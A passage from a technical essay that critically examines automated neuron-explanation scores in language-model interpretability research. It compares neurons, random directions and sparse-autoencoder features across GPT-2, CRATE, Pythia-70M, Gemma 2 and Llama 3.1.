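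According to the notice (copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms), the models behave very similarly with either version. But the neuron activations do change. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, one activation in a hundred was off by more than about 0.08, and one in a thousand by more than about 0.17. OpenAI used the affected activations to write and score the explanations, both in the paper and in the public datasets, so anyone who reuses the data will have the same error.

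GELU never gives a value below about −0.17, so an error of 0.009 is noticeable when a neuron is barely active. Correlations depend mostly on strong activations, where the error matters much less. The error also affected the activity of both neurons and directions. It could have changed the third decimal of 0.718 or 0.147, and perhaps the second, but it could not plausibly explain the gap of 0.571 between them.

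### Other activation functions

If the activation function f is what makes neurons special, changing it should change their scores. To test this, Jeff Wu trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one that Gabriel Goh suggested. Bills and colleagues report that explanation scores improved.

One would expect this result if a sparser function pushes features onto single neurons. But a sparse function also makes neurons largely inactive on most text, which could raise top-and-random scores by itself. A vague explanation that only distinguishes strongly activating fragments from random ones would score better, even if the neuron were no more meaningful.

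Scoring random directions in the retrained models would help separate these possibilities, because it would show how much easier the layer had become to describe along directions other than its neurons. Scoring thresholded directions would show how much of the improvement came from rarer activation.

### CRATE

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, went further and replaced most of the transformer block. Their network, CRATE, has a sparse-coding step where GPT-2 has an MLP layer. The step looks for a small set of non-negative activations from which a matrix D can rebuild the input x. It does so in two rounds:

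a₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ − ηDᵀ(Da₁ − x) − ηλ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first round produces an estimate, a₁, and the second corrects it by comparing the rebuilt vector Da₁ with x. Subtracting the constant ηλ in each round pushes small activations to zero. The numbers in a₂ are CRATE's neurons, and the block passes on Da₂.

Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with the same depth and width on the same text, then scored their neurons by the method of Bills and colleagues. They used Mistral-7B as the explainer and LLaMA-2-7B as the simulator. Both are far weaker than GPT-4, which is probably part of the reason all the scores are so low. They left out the last layer of the 6- and 12-layer models.

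| Layers | CRATE, top-and-random | GPT-2, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only | GPT-2, random-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

CRATE's neurons score higher than GPT-2's at every depth except in the one-layer models, where GPT-2's score about twice as high. Bai and Ma emphasise an improvement of up to 103 per cent. That figure is the random-only result for six layers, where the score rises from 0.031 to 0.064, and it looks large because both scores are small. In the largest models, the top-and-random scores of CRATE and GPT-2 differ by only 0.005.

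Leaving out the last layer increased CRATE's lead on top-and-random scoring in the six-layer models from 0.019 to 0.026. CRATE still led by about 0.027 over the first five layers when the simulator was LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger than the original simulator. However, GPT-2's neurons scored higher in the first layer with either simulator.

CRATE is also worse at predicting text. With three layers its loss was 3.46, against 3.11 for GPT-2. A weaker model might score higher because its features are simpler and easier to describe. Bai and Ma tested this by scoring CRATE halfway through training and again at the end, and the scores rose as the model improved. They also note that the 12-layer CRATE has almost exactly as many parameters as the six-layer GPT-2 and still scores higher. Poor performance or small size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

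Rarer activity does not seem to be the answer either. CRATE's neurons were active more often than GPT-2's, which is surprising for a network designed around sparsity. Bai and Ma explain that the two sets of neurons have different functions. GPT-2's MLP neurons compute an update that the block adds to the residual stream, whereas CRATE's block passes everything through its neurons, including what was already in the stream.

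This difference could explain the higher scores without any change in how features line up with neurons. The stream contains a lot of easily described information, such as the current token, and in CRATE this information is available to every neuron and every random direction. Bai and Ma compared neurons between two networks but included no random directions from either, so the higher scores could be a property of the whole layer rather than being specific to its neurons.

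### Self-ablating transformers

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) changes how a transformer is trained but not its final architecture. During training, extra gating weights select the few most relevant neurons and attention units for each input and switch off the rest. The training loss is the sum of two next-token prediction losses, one with every unit switched on and one with only the selected units. Removing the gates after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

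They trained small eight-block models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. To limit costs, they scored the neurons of only one self-ablated model, which kept two units at a time, using GPT-4o mini. The mean explanation score was 0.46, against 0.41 for a baseline trained without the gates. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 16 per cent, from 5.73 to 6.66.

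Explanation scores, including the baseline's, mean little when compared across studies. Ordinary neurons in a tiny model trained on children's stories scored 0.41, nearly three times as high as the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and scores also tend to be lower for larger subject models.

This experiment is in one way a cleaner test than CRATE, because the scored network has the same activation function and flow of information as the baseline and differs only in its learned weights. Ferrao and colleagues attribute the higher score to neurons becoming more specialised, and a separate analysis gives some support for this. In the fifth block, for example, the neurons responded to three types of token instead of eight, though the first three blocks showed no change. They also found that the self-ablated models were less sparse, but they define sparsity from the weights, so this doesn't show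 how often the neurons are active.

With one trained model on each side, a difference of 0.05 could partly be due to chance in training. This comparison also lacks random directions, so it is unclear whether the neurons improved or the whole layer did. Suppose random directions scored 0.20 in the baseline and 0.25 in the self-ablated model (both figures are invented). Neurons would then beat random directions by 0.21 in both models, and the training would have made the layer easier to describe without increasing the neurons' advantage. If random directions stayed at 0.20, that advantage would have grown from 0.21 to 0.26, which would be good evidence that features had moved towards the neuron axes.

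CRATE offers an indirect hint about the second possibility. Bai and Ma trained sparse autoencoders on both CRATE and GPT-2 and scored the resulting features. If CRATE's neurons were already close to the best directions, its autoencoder features should have scored little better than its neurons. On top-and-random scoring, the features scored 0.102 lower than the neurons for CRATE and 0.065 higher for GPT-2. But under a version of the score developed at Anthropic, which uses fragments of only eight tokens and samples the whole range of activation, the features scored 0.348 higher for CRATE and 0.381 higher for GPT-2. By that measure, CRATE's neurons left almost as much room for improvement as GPT-2's.

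## Pythia-70M: random directions in the MLP layer and the residual stream

Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI, has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and 512 coordinates in the residual stream. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues scored its neurons alongside random directions from the same layers, which the experiments with CRATE and self-ablating transformers did not do. They mainly wanted to know whether SAE features are easier to explain than other units, so random directions were one baseline among several.

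The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* covers MLP layer 1 and the residual stream at layer 2. A later paper on the same work, published at ICLR 2024, covers all six layers. In the post, the residual stream's axes (its individual coordinates) at first seemed clearly easier to explain than random directions, but in the paper they were no easier.

### Five kinds of unit

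The post and the paper both use the four-step explain-and-simulate procedure, with 50,000 fragments of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Cunningham and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the simulator because scoring requires the simulator's probabilities for each token, which OpenAI's public API did not provide for GPT-4. They scored 40 to 150 units per method for the post and 150 per method for the paper's main comparison.

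Besides neurons (or residual axes) and random directions, they scored directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by variance. ICA looks for directions whose activities are as independent of one another as possible, which in practice means activities that are far from normally distributed. Because ICA was slow to run, they used only about 65,000 activation vectors for it in the post, compared with about a million for PCA.

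The fifth kind of unit was the SAE feature. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

and training minimises

|x − x̂|² + α Σ cₖ

Each row of M is a direction, and each entry of c is the activity of one feature. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, so the features miss some of what the layer contains.

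The post's sampling method affects its results. It ranked fragments by the unit's average activation over all 64 tokens, which favours text on which the unit is moderately active throughout. For example, a fragment with a single activation of 10 and zeros elsewhere averages 0.16, so it ranks below a fragment in which every token has an activation of 0.5.

Second, a random fragment had to contain some variation in the unit's activity. A random direction varies on every fragment, so its random fragments are an ordinary sample of text. For a unit that is active on one token in 1,000, only about 1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6 per cent of fragments qualify if the activations are scattered independently, and all its "random" fragments come from that 6 per cent. The procedure also skipped any unit with fewer than 20 qualifying fragments among the 50,000, which could exclude rare SAE features but would hardly ever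 exclude a random direction.

### Scores in the MLP layers

In MLP layer 1, SAE features had a higher mean top-and-random score than either neurons or random directions. The post concludes that the network's features are only weakly tied to the neuron axes. The result supports part of this claim by showing, as the search in GPT-2 small also did, that the layer contains directions that are easier to explain than its neurons. It doesn't show how weak the tie is, because that depends on the neuron gap, and the post's discussion of this layer never compares neurons with random directions.

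The features came from a single autoencoder with 2,048 hidden units, the same as the number of neurons. One feature shows how a fairly good explanation can lose points. GPT-4 explained the feature as the dollar sign in financial text, and this explanation scored 0.38. In one of the top fragments, a list of prices, the feature's activations were about 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", and zero on the other 11 tokens in the excerpt. A simulator that marked only the dollar sign would get a correlation of 0.55 on those 14 tokens, while one that marked all three currency symbols equally would get 0.98. The direction was easier to describe than its score suggests, and the same could be true of some neurons.

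PCA and ICA directions scored no higher than neurons in this layer. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal directions were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. The experiment took the principal directions in order of variance, so PCA's mean score depends on how many are scored. For example, if the first 30 scored 0.4 and the rest 0.1 (both invented figures), the mean would be 0.33 for the first 40 directions, 0.16 for the first 150, and 0.10 for the full set. Neurons have no such order, so the first 40 are as good a sample as any other 40.

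The 30 good directions also suggest that this layer's dominant patterns are easy to describe in words. Neurons would therefore probably outscore covariance-matched directions by less than they outscored the uniformly drawn ones in the experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to all six MLP layers, with what they call mixed success. They still found many features that scored higher than neurons, but many of the autoencoders' hidden units never became active on any text, especially after the early layers. In an autoencoder with twice as many hidden units as the layer has neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The mean for SAE features then leaves out the rest, while the mean for neurons includes every neuron in the sample, however hard it is to explain.

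### Adding a threshold to random directions

An SAE feature's bias b gives it an advantage unrelated to its direction. The bias is almost always negative, so the feature stays at zero until the activity along its direction passes a threshold. This removes small fluctuations caused by other features. A plain random direction keeps them, but might score just as well if it had a threshold too.

To check this, the post added a negative bias and a ReLU to random directions and to neurons, and removed the bias from SAE features. If the threshold explained the features' lead, random directions should have scored closer to the features, or the features should have dropped to the level of random directions. On top-and-random scoring, random directions did not noticeably improve, and features without the bias still scored well above both neurons and random directions.

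Random-only scoring gave different results. Adding the threshold may have slightly improved the scores for neurons and random directions, while removing it from SAE features made their explanations almost useless for predicting activity. So the direction matters for recognising text on which a feature is strongly active, but on ordinary text the threshold is needed too, because without it the simulator mostly has to predict interference from everything else in the layer.

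The post suggests that a threshold has two opposing effects on top-and-random scores. It removes noise, which should make the unit easier to explain. It also changes the random fragments, since these must contain some activity. With a high threshold, they become more like the top fragments, which makes the two harder for the simulator to distinguish. A threshold could therefore make random directions easier to explain without raising their score.

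The control probably didn't make random directions as sparse as SAE features either. The post describes the added bias as proportionally sized, which may mean proportional to the spread of the unit's activity. If so, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, for example, would leave a normally distributed direction active on 16 per cent of tokens, but a unit that is either on or off, and on for 1 per cent of tokens, would be active on only that 1 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that cutting off weak activity does not make an arbitrary direction easy to explain, but weaker evidence about random directions that are active as rarely as a typical feature.

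For the paper, Cunningham and colleagues used another control of this kind, allowing only K of the PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active features in an autoencoder for the same layer. This restriction accounted for only a small part of the SAE features' lead in the residual stream. The control complements the test on random directions because it limits how often directions are active when they already follow some structure in the data.

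### Fragment-level patterns in the residual stream

In the post's first results for layer 2 of the residual stream, the mean top-and-random score was no higher for SAE features than for the residual axes. The axes scored well above random directions, and even above the neurons of the MLP layer. These results were surprising because the rotation argument gives a reason to expect MLP neurons to be special, but no reason to expect it of the residual axes.

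SAE features beat every baseline when the correlation covered only the top fragments or only the random fragments, but not when it covered all ten.

This is possible because a correlation over mixed text also depends on how well the simulator distinguishes active fragments from the rest. For example, a unit's activations might average 8 in a top fragment and 1 in a random fragment, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A simulator that can identify the kind of text, but not which tokens activate the unit most, would predict 8 for every token in the top fragment and 1 for every token in the random one.

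The overall mean is 4.5, and each fragment's mean is 3.5 away from it. The variance between the fragments is therefore B = 3.5² = 12.25, and the variance inside them is W = 1. The simulator captures all of B and none of W, so

r = √(B / (B + W)) = √(12.25 / 13.25) ≈ 0.96

Inside either fragment, the predictions are constant and explain nothing. A simulator that also predicted every token perfectly would score 1, only 0.04 more.

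The same guess gives a score near zero for a unit that responds to single tokens. If the unit has an activation of 10 on one token of the top fragment and 0 everywhere else, the two means are 0.16 and 0, and predicting them gives a correlation of about 0.09. To score well, the simulator has to find the right token. Top-and-random scoring therefore gives an advantage to units that stay active over long stretches of text, as many residual axes did. Some of the highest-scoring axes were active throughout text made up largely of numbers, and an explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to pick out those passages.

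A unit doesn't need to be as extreme as the one in the example. Suppose a direction's activity is normally distributed with variance 1, and a share ρ of that variance is common to all 64 tokens of a fragment. The fragment averages then have a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/64), and the top 20 of 50,000 lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.1, the top fragments are 1.22 above the random ones, so B = 0.61² ≈ 0.37. The remaining variance averages about 0.95 over the two halves, so a simulator that only distinguishes top fragments from random ones can score up to √(0.37 / 1.32) ≈ 0.53. With ρ = 0.3, it can reach about 0.74. Modest slow variation can produce these scores because the procedure selects the fragments in which it is largest.

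However, this doesn't explain why the axes beat random directions, since both went through the same procedure. A random direction mixes all 512 coordinates, so it also contains their slow variation. It may score lower because it combines many slow patterns, such as numbers, computer code and foreign languages, and no short phrase covers the mixture. The axes could only have done better if single patterns lay close to single axes, and the post describes these fragment-level patterns as somewhat aligned with the axes. The confound shows that the axes' high scores exaggerate how well the explanations predict activity within a passage, but it does not by itself remove the evidence that the axes differ from random directions.

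Random-only scoring reduces the problem because it doesn't select the most extreme fragments, but doesn't eliminate it, since random fragments also differ in their average activations. A stricter score would subtract each fragment's mean from the real and predicted activations before computing the correlation, which would give the simulator in the first example no credit.

### What the paper found

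Cunningham and colleagues wrote in the paper that they did not find residual axes any more interpretable than random directions. That statement ends a passage on random-only scores, so it may not contradict the top-and-random result in the post. In the paper, they also set negative activity to zero for both residual axes and random directions. In the post, they applied a cutoff only where it was part of a unit's definition, so ordinary axes and random directions kept their negative values. The paper also covers six layers, compared with one in the post.

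The paper's result is better evidence about the whole model. A lead at one layer, on a score that favours slow patterns, is weak evidence that the axes are natural units. But the two results are compatible if the axes align slightly with patterns that last for a whole passage and hardly at all with those that change from token to token.

SAE features did better in the paper than in the post. They scored far above the other methods in the early layers on top-and-random scoring, about the same as ICA at layer 4, and barely higher than the baselines at layer 5. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them. In that case, low scores for neurons and random directions in late layers would also be due more to the explainer's limits than to the directions themselves.

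Autoencoders with fewer hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions produced features that scored about as well as those from larger autoencoders, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The autoencoder features' higher scores therefore do not prove superposition.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of an axis that looks more meaningful than it is. One SAE feature was active almost only on apostrophes. As the residual axis that best represented an apostrophe, they chose axis 21. Its strongest activations included many apostrophes, but its weaker ones had little to do with them. The SAE feature depended more on nine other axes than on axis 21, and none of those nine had apostrophes among its top activations. An explainer given only the top fragments could label axis 21 an apostrophe detector, even though the information is spread over many axes.

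Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found a reason for caution about the SAE scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with random weights. The features scored relatively low in Pythia-70M, but in larger models their scores were close to those of features from the trained models.

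### Outlier dimensions and Adam

There is good evidence that training can make residual axes unusual. Transformers often have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with much larger values or variance than the rest. In the 200-million-parameter model that Anthropic studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

The likely cause is that Adam scales each weight's update separately, which makes training depend on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's absolute value. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (0.71, 0.71), and Adam's step becomes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would take the same step in either case because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

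Cunningham and colleagues instead attribute the effect to Adam storing gradients with limited numerical precision. They cite Anthropic for this, but Anthropic had argued against that explanation. Its researchers trained one model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. Heavy tails appeared along the axes the layers used for computation but not along the stream's own axes. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost vanished everywhere. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so the network did not need special axes to cope with rounding errors. Anthropic still suspected Adam, but had not yet tried another optimiser.

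Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with GPT-2 models in *From Attention to Activation*. The excess kurtosis across coordinates was about 137 with Adam, 67 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight separately) and 0 with SGD. Their SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so it may not have learned enough to develop outliers. The experiment in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* avoided this problem by continuing SGD training for about 16 times as many steps, until the model matched the loss of the one trained with Adam. Excess kurtosis stayed near 0 with SGD and passed 100 with Adam.

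The choice of axes seems to matter more than the scaling. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that optimisers such as Shampoo and SOAP, which adapt their steps along rotated axes, produce fewer outliers than Adam. Kaul and colleagues rotated the gradients before an Adam-style update, and their models had almost no outliers and performed just as well.

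Unusual axes need not be easy to explain, though. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the text is, and suspect that they do not represent anything in it. An axis that is always large but hardly varies would give GPT-4 little to describe. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink outliers during training, treats the dominant directions in a network as meaningful but their extreme size as a side effect of the optimiser.

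Some outlier dimensions do carry useful information. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight language models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task with a single cutoff on the coordinate with the largest variance. This lost only about 3 per cent of the full model's performance on average in GPT-2, and about 13 per cent in Pythia-70M.

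Outliers should also have little effect on average explanation scores in Pythia-70M. Rudman and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. They found only four in Pythia-70M across all tasks and training runs, compared with 62 in BERT. If each of four outliers scored 0.5 higher than a typical axis, the mean over all 512 axes would rise by only 0.004.

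Variance in Pythia-70M is fairly spread out as well. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 113 out of 512 at the final layer, whereas variance in the GPT-2 models is concentrated in far fewer directions. Adam could therefore have given Pythia-70M a few unusual axes without making the average axis any easier to explain than a random direction. The comparison might give a different result in a model with stronger outliers.

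### Skew and kurtosis

Cunningham and colleagues found the weak link between heavy tails and explanation scores in residual-stream SAE features. They correlated the features' scores with four properties of the features' activity. One of these, skew, measures how asymmetric a distribution is, and is positive if the long tail is on the high side.

| Property | Correlation in the paper's table | Correlation in the paper's text |
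|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.09 | not given |
| Variance | 0.02 | not given |
| Skew | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Kurtosis | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The text and the table give different correlations, and the difference for kurtosis is large enough to change which property looks more important. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in scores, and one of 0.15 for about 2 per cent.

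Heavy tails may still matter for the gap between neurons and random directions, because these figures cover only SAE features, which training had already made sparse. Among such features, small differences in kurtosis may make little difference to the score, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. Adding random directions with nearly normal activity would widen the range of kurtosis, and the correlation over both groups could be much higher. ICA provides some indirect evidence that heavy tails matter, since it is designed to find directions whose activity is far from normal and was the best of the paper's alternatives to SAE features.

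### Sampling error

With 40 to 150 units per method, chance can produce differences of the size that matters here. If scores have standard deviation σ in both groups and each group has n units, the difference between the two means has a standard error of

σ √(2/n)

With σ = 0.2 and n = 50, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √0.04 = 0.04, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.08 on each side. For comparison, the mean score of neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 small was only 0.147. If neurons in Pythia-70M scored 0.15 and random directions 0.10, an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect the difference or even show random directions scoring higher.

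The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption and may be too low. The paper lists the first five SAE features from layer 1 of the residual stream, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Their standard deviation is 0.28, which would raise the uncertainty to 0.11. Five features are too few for a reliable estimate, and scores for neurons or random directions may vary less.

The post's charts show a 95 per cent interval around each mean. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test of the difference between two means. With 50 units and a standard deviation of 0.2, each interval extends 0.055 on either side of its mean, so two intervals overlap until the means are 0.11 apart, but a difference of 0.08 would already be hard to attribute to chance.

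The paper scores 150 units per method in each layer, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.045 in any one layer's gap. Combining all six layers would give 900 units per method and an uncertainty of about 0.02, if the gap were the same in each. The finding that residual axes are no more interpretable than random directions is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for the axes, but the paper could have missed an advantage of 0.03 in a single layer. Measuring a gap to within 0.02 in one layer would take about 770 units per group. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has only 512 axes, so a researcher would have to score all of them and add extra random directions to reach that precision.

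## Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B: neurons near the random baseline

Paulo and colleagues (ICML 2025) scored neurons in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. They compared the neurons from both models with a single set of random directions, apparently from Gemma. They found that SAE features are much easier to explain than neurons, and that neurons do only slightly better than random directions. The finding about SAE features is solid, but the comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because those directions probably came from a different part of the network than the neurons and, in Llama's case, from a different model.

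### Why they gave up simulation

One reason was cost, because a simulator produces a number for every token, while in detection and fuzzing the model gives one yes-or-no answer per passage. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million features on five passages each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing.

When scoring takes less compute, each unit can be tested on many more passages. Paulo and colleagues think top-and-random scoring reduces noise with little compute but is biased towards the strongest activations. For each unit, they instead used 100 passages on which it was inactive and 100 on which it was active, with ten of the active passages from each decile (tenth) of its activation distribution. A barely active passage therefore counts as much as one of the strongest. The passages were 32 tokens long and came from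 10 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the explanations and scored them.

They also argue that yes-or-no predictions suit SAE features. Such a feature is zero on almost every token, so most of the variance in its activity comes from whether it is active. Across 600 SAE features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens.

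In the first version of the pipeline, EleutherAI noticed that the scoring model for fuzzing accepted most correctly marked passages but rejected almost none of the incorrectly marked ones. Balanced accuracy keeps this bias from inflating the score by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of passage. A scorer that accepts 90 per cent of the correct passages and rejects 30 per cent of the incorrect ones gets 0.60.

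### Making neurons and random directions sparse

Detection requires passages on which the unit is inactive. If a direction had positive activity on half of all tokens, independently from one token to the next, it would be inactive throughout only about one in four billion 32-token passages. Paulo and colleagues therefore kept only the k most active neurons on each token, with k set to 32 or 256, and treated the rest as inactive.

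Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. If these neurons were the units, the average neuron would be active on 0.22 per cent of tokens with k = 32 and on 1.8 per cent with k = 256. If its activations were scattered independently, it would be active at least once in about 7 per cent and 44 per cent of passages, respectively.

As a side effect of this treatment, whether a neuron counts as active depends partly on the other neurons' activations, which an explanation of that one neuron can't cover. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 counts as active on a token where the 32nd-largest activation is 1.9, but as inactive on one where the 32nd-largest is 2.1.

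The random baseline was an untrained SAE with 131,072 directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. Only the 50 most active directions stayed on for each token, roughly as many as in the trained Gemma SAEs. An average random direction was therefore active on about one token in 2,600.

Even random directions can pick up a pattern, because the 50 active directions are those most closely aligned with the token's activation vector, so tokens with similar vectors tend to share them. As a rough estimate, if each direction's activity is normally distributed and the cutoff is fixed at about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, a random direction that is active on one token has about a 4 per cent chance of being active on another token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. That is about 100 times its usual rate. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested the same kind of geometric effect for BERT,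 and it could be enough to lift random directions above chance.

### The scores

The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of units in brackets.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Random directions, top 50 of 131,072 | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma neurons, top 256 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
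| Gemma neurons, top 32 | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Llama neurons, top 256 | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| Llama neurons, top 32 | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama SAE on MLP outputs, 262,000 features | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
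| Llama SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 features | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |

In Gemma, the median top-32 neuron has a higher fuzzing score than three quarters of the random directions. The ranges for neurons and SAE features also overlap a little, so the best quarter of neurons score higher than the worst quarter of SAE features. In Llama, the top-32 neurons have almost the same median and quartiles as the random directions.

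The difference of 0.07 between neurons and random directions in Gemma is too large to be due to chance if the samples were of a reasonable size. Its standard error would be 0.008 with 500 units of each kind, about the size of the main set of SAE features that Paulo and colleagues used to compare methods, and 0.025 with 50 of each. These estimates assume a normal distribution, whose middle half is about 1.35 standard deviations wide and whose median has a standard error of about 1.25 standard deviations divided by √n.

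Another concern is that fuzzing may not measure the explanation at all. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that every incorrect test passage produced by EleutherAI's current code has a mark at the same position, where correct passages rarely have one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that position is unmarked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978 without using the explanation or the text.

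The median of 0.51 for shuffled explanations suggests that the scorer did not rely on such clues, because a scorer that did would do well with any explanation. But the number of marked tokens is also a clue, and its strength may depend on how often a unit is active. Chen found that language models did somewhat better on features for which the count alone revealed the answer, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This may only mean that features with sharp activations are easier to explain. Still, neurons and random directions differed in sparsity, so a difference of a few hundredths between their scores could come partly from the test passages.

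### How the baseline changes the result

One way to summarise the scores is to ask how much of the SAE's lead the neurons achieve. With N for the neurons' score, S for the SAE's and B for the baseline, the share is

(N − B) / (S − B)

In fuzzing, the lead of Gemma's top-32 neurons over shuffled explanations is (0.62 − 0.51) / (0.76 − 0.51) = 44 per cent of the SAE features' lead. Over random directions, it is (0.62 − 0.55) / (0.76 − 0.55) = 33 per cent. A higher baseline always lowers this share when neurons score below SAE features, because it subtracts the same amount from both leads and the neurons' lead is smaller.

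| Neurons | Fuzzing, over shuffled | Fuzzing, over random | Detection, over shuffled | Detection, over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, top 32 | 44% | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| Gemma, top 256 | 32% | 19% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama, top 32 | 13% | 0% | 6% | −3% |
| Llama, top 256 | 10% | −4% | 6% | −3% |

These shares use the largest SAE on each model's residual stream. They are sensitive to rounding because the published medians have only two decimals. The 33 per cent could be from 29 to 38 per cent, and the small negative numbers for Llama may well be zero.

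Explanations of Gemma's neurons contain real information about those neurons, since they do better than explanations of other units (the shuffled baseline). But a random direction gets about a third of that advantage (0.04 out of 0.11). Gemma's neurons seem nearly half as good as SAE features when measured against the shuffled baseline, but only a third as good when measured against the random one. Llama's neurons seem no better than random directions.

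Paulo and colleagues report only one shuffled baseline, apparently for SAE features. Without a shuffled baseline for random directions, it is unclear whether their 0.55 comes from patterns common to the whole layer or from something particular to each direction.

### Different sites and different models

All of these comparisons with random directions assume that the neurons and the directions come from the same activations. Paulo and colleagues never specify which activations they call neurons, or from which layers. Most of the neuron research they cite concerns MLP neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites their result as one about MLP neurons. But the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues describe as trained on the MLP use its outputs. If their neurons were coordinates of those outputs, the scores would provide little evidence about the privileged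 basis. The activation function does not act on those coordinates, and Arora and colleagues needed far more output coordinates than MLP neurons to account for the model's behaviour.

They don't state where the random SAE was applied either, but it was probably Gemma's residual stream. It has exactly as many directions as their largest Gemma SAEs, which are all for the residual stream. Their Gemma SAEs for MLP outputs have only 16,000 features. They also matched its sparsity to that of the Gemma SAEs, and they repeat its score alongside experiments on the residual stream.

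The 0.07 difference in Gemma probably compares MLP neurons with random directions in the residual stream, so it isn't strictly a gap between neurons and random directions in the same layer. Random directions in the MLP layer might score higher or lower than 0.55, because the two sites have different geometry and only the MLP layer has an activation function that makes most coordinates small.

The problem is worse for Llama because the paper has no random baseline for that model. The match at 0.55 is between neurons in Llama and random directions in Gemma. If random directions in Llama scored 0.51, its neurons would have a modest lead of 0.04, but if they scored 0.58, its neurons would be worse than random. Borrowing the shuffled baseline is less of a problem, because with equal numbers of active and inactive passages it should be close to 0.5 in any model.

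The SAE features' lead over neurons does not depend on the residual stream. In Llama, the features trained on MLP outputs score 0.79 in fuzzing, 0.24 higher than neurons.

Neurons and random directions also differ in sparsity. If Gemma had about as many neurons as Llama, keeping 32 per token (k = 32) would leave each neuron active about six times as often as a random direction. Keeping only the top five or six would make them equally rare. Gemma's fuzzing score rose from 0.59 to 0.62 when k fell from 256 to 32, so a stricter limit might raise it further. Each random direction could also have a threshold learned in training, instead of a fixed number of directions being kept per token. Later work tried this approach in Gemma 2 2B.

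### Weak activations

Sampling evenly from the deciles is hard on a neuron that has one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Suppose an explanation fits the strongest fifth of a neuron's activations perfectly and none of the others. In detection, the scorer picks out 20 of the 100 active passages and correctly rejects all 100 inactive ones, so its accuracy is

(20 + 100) / 200 = 0.60

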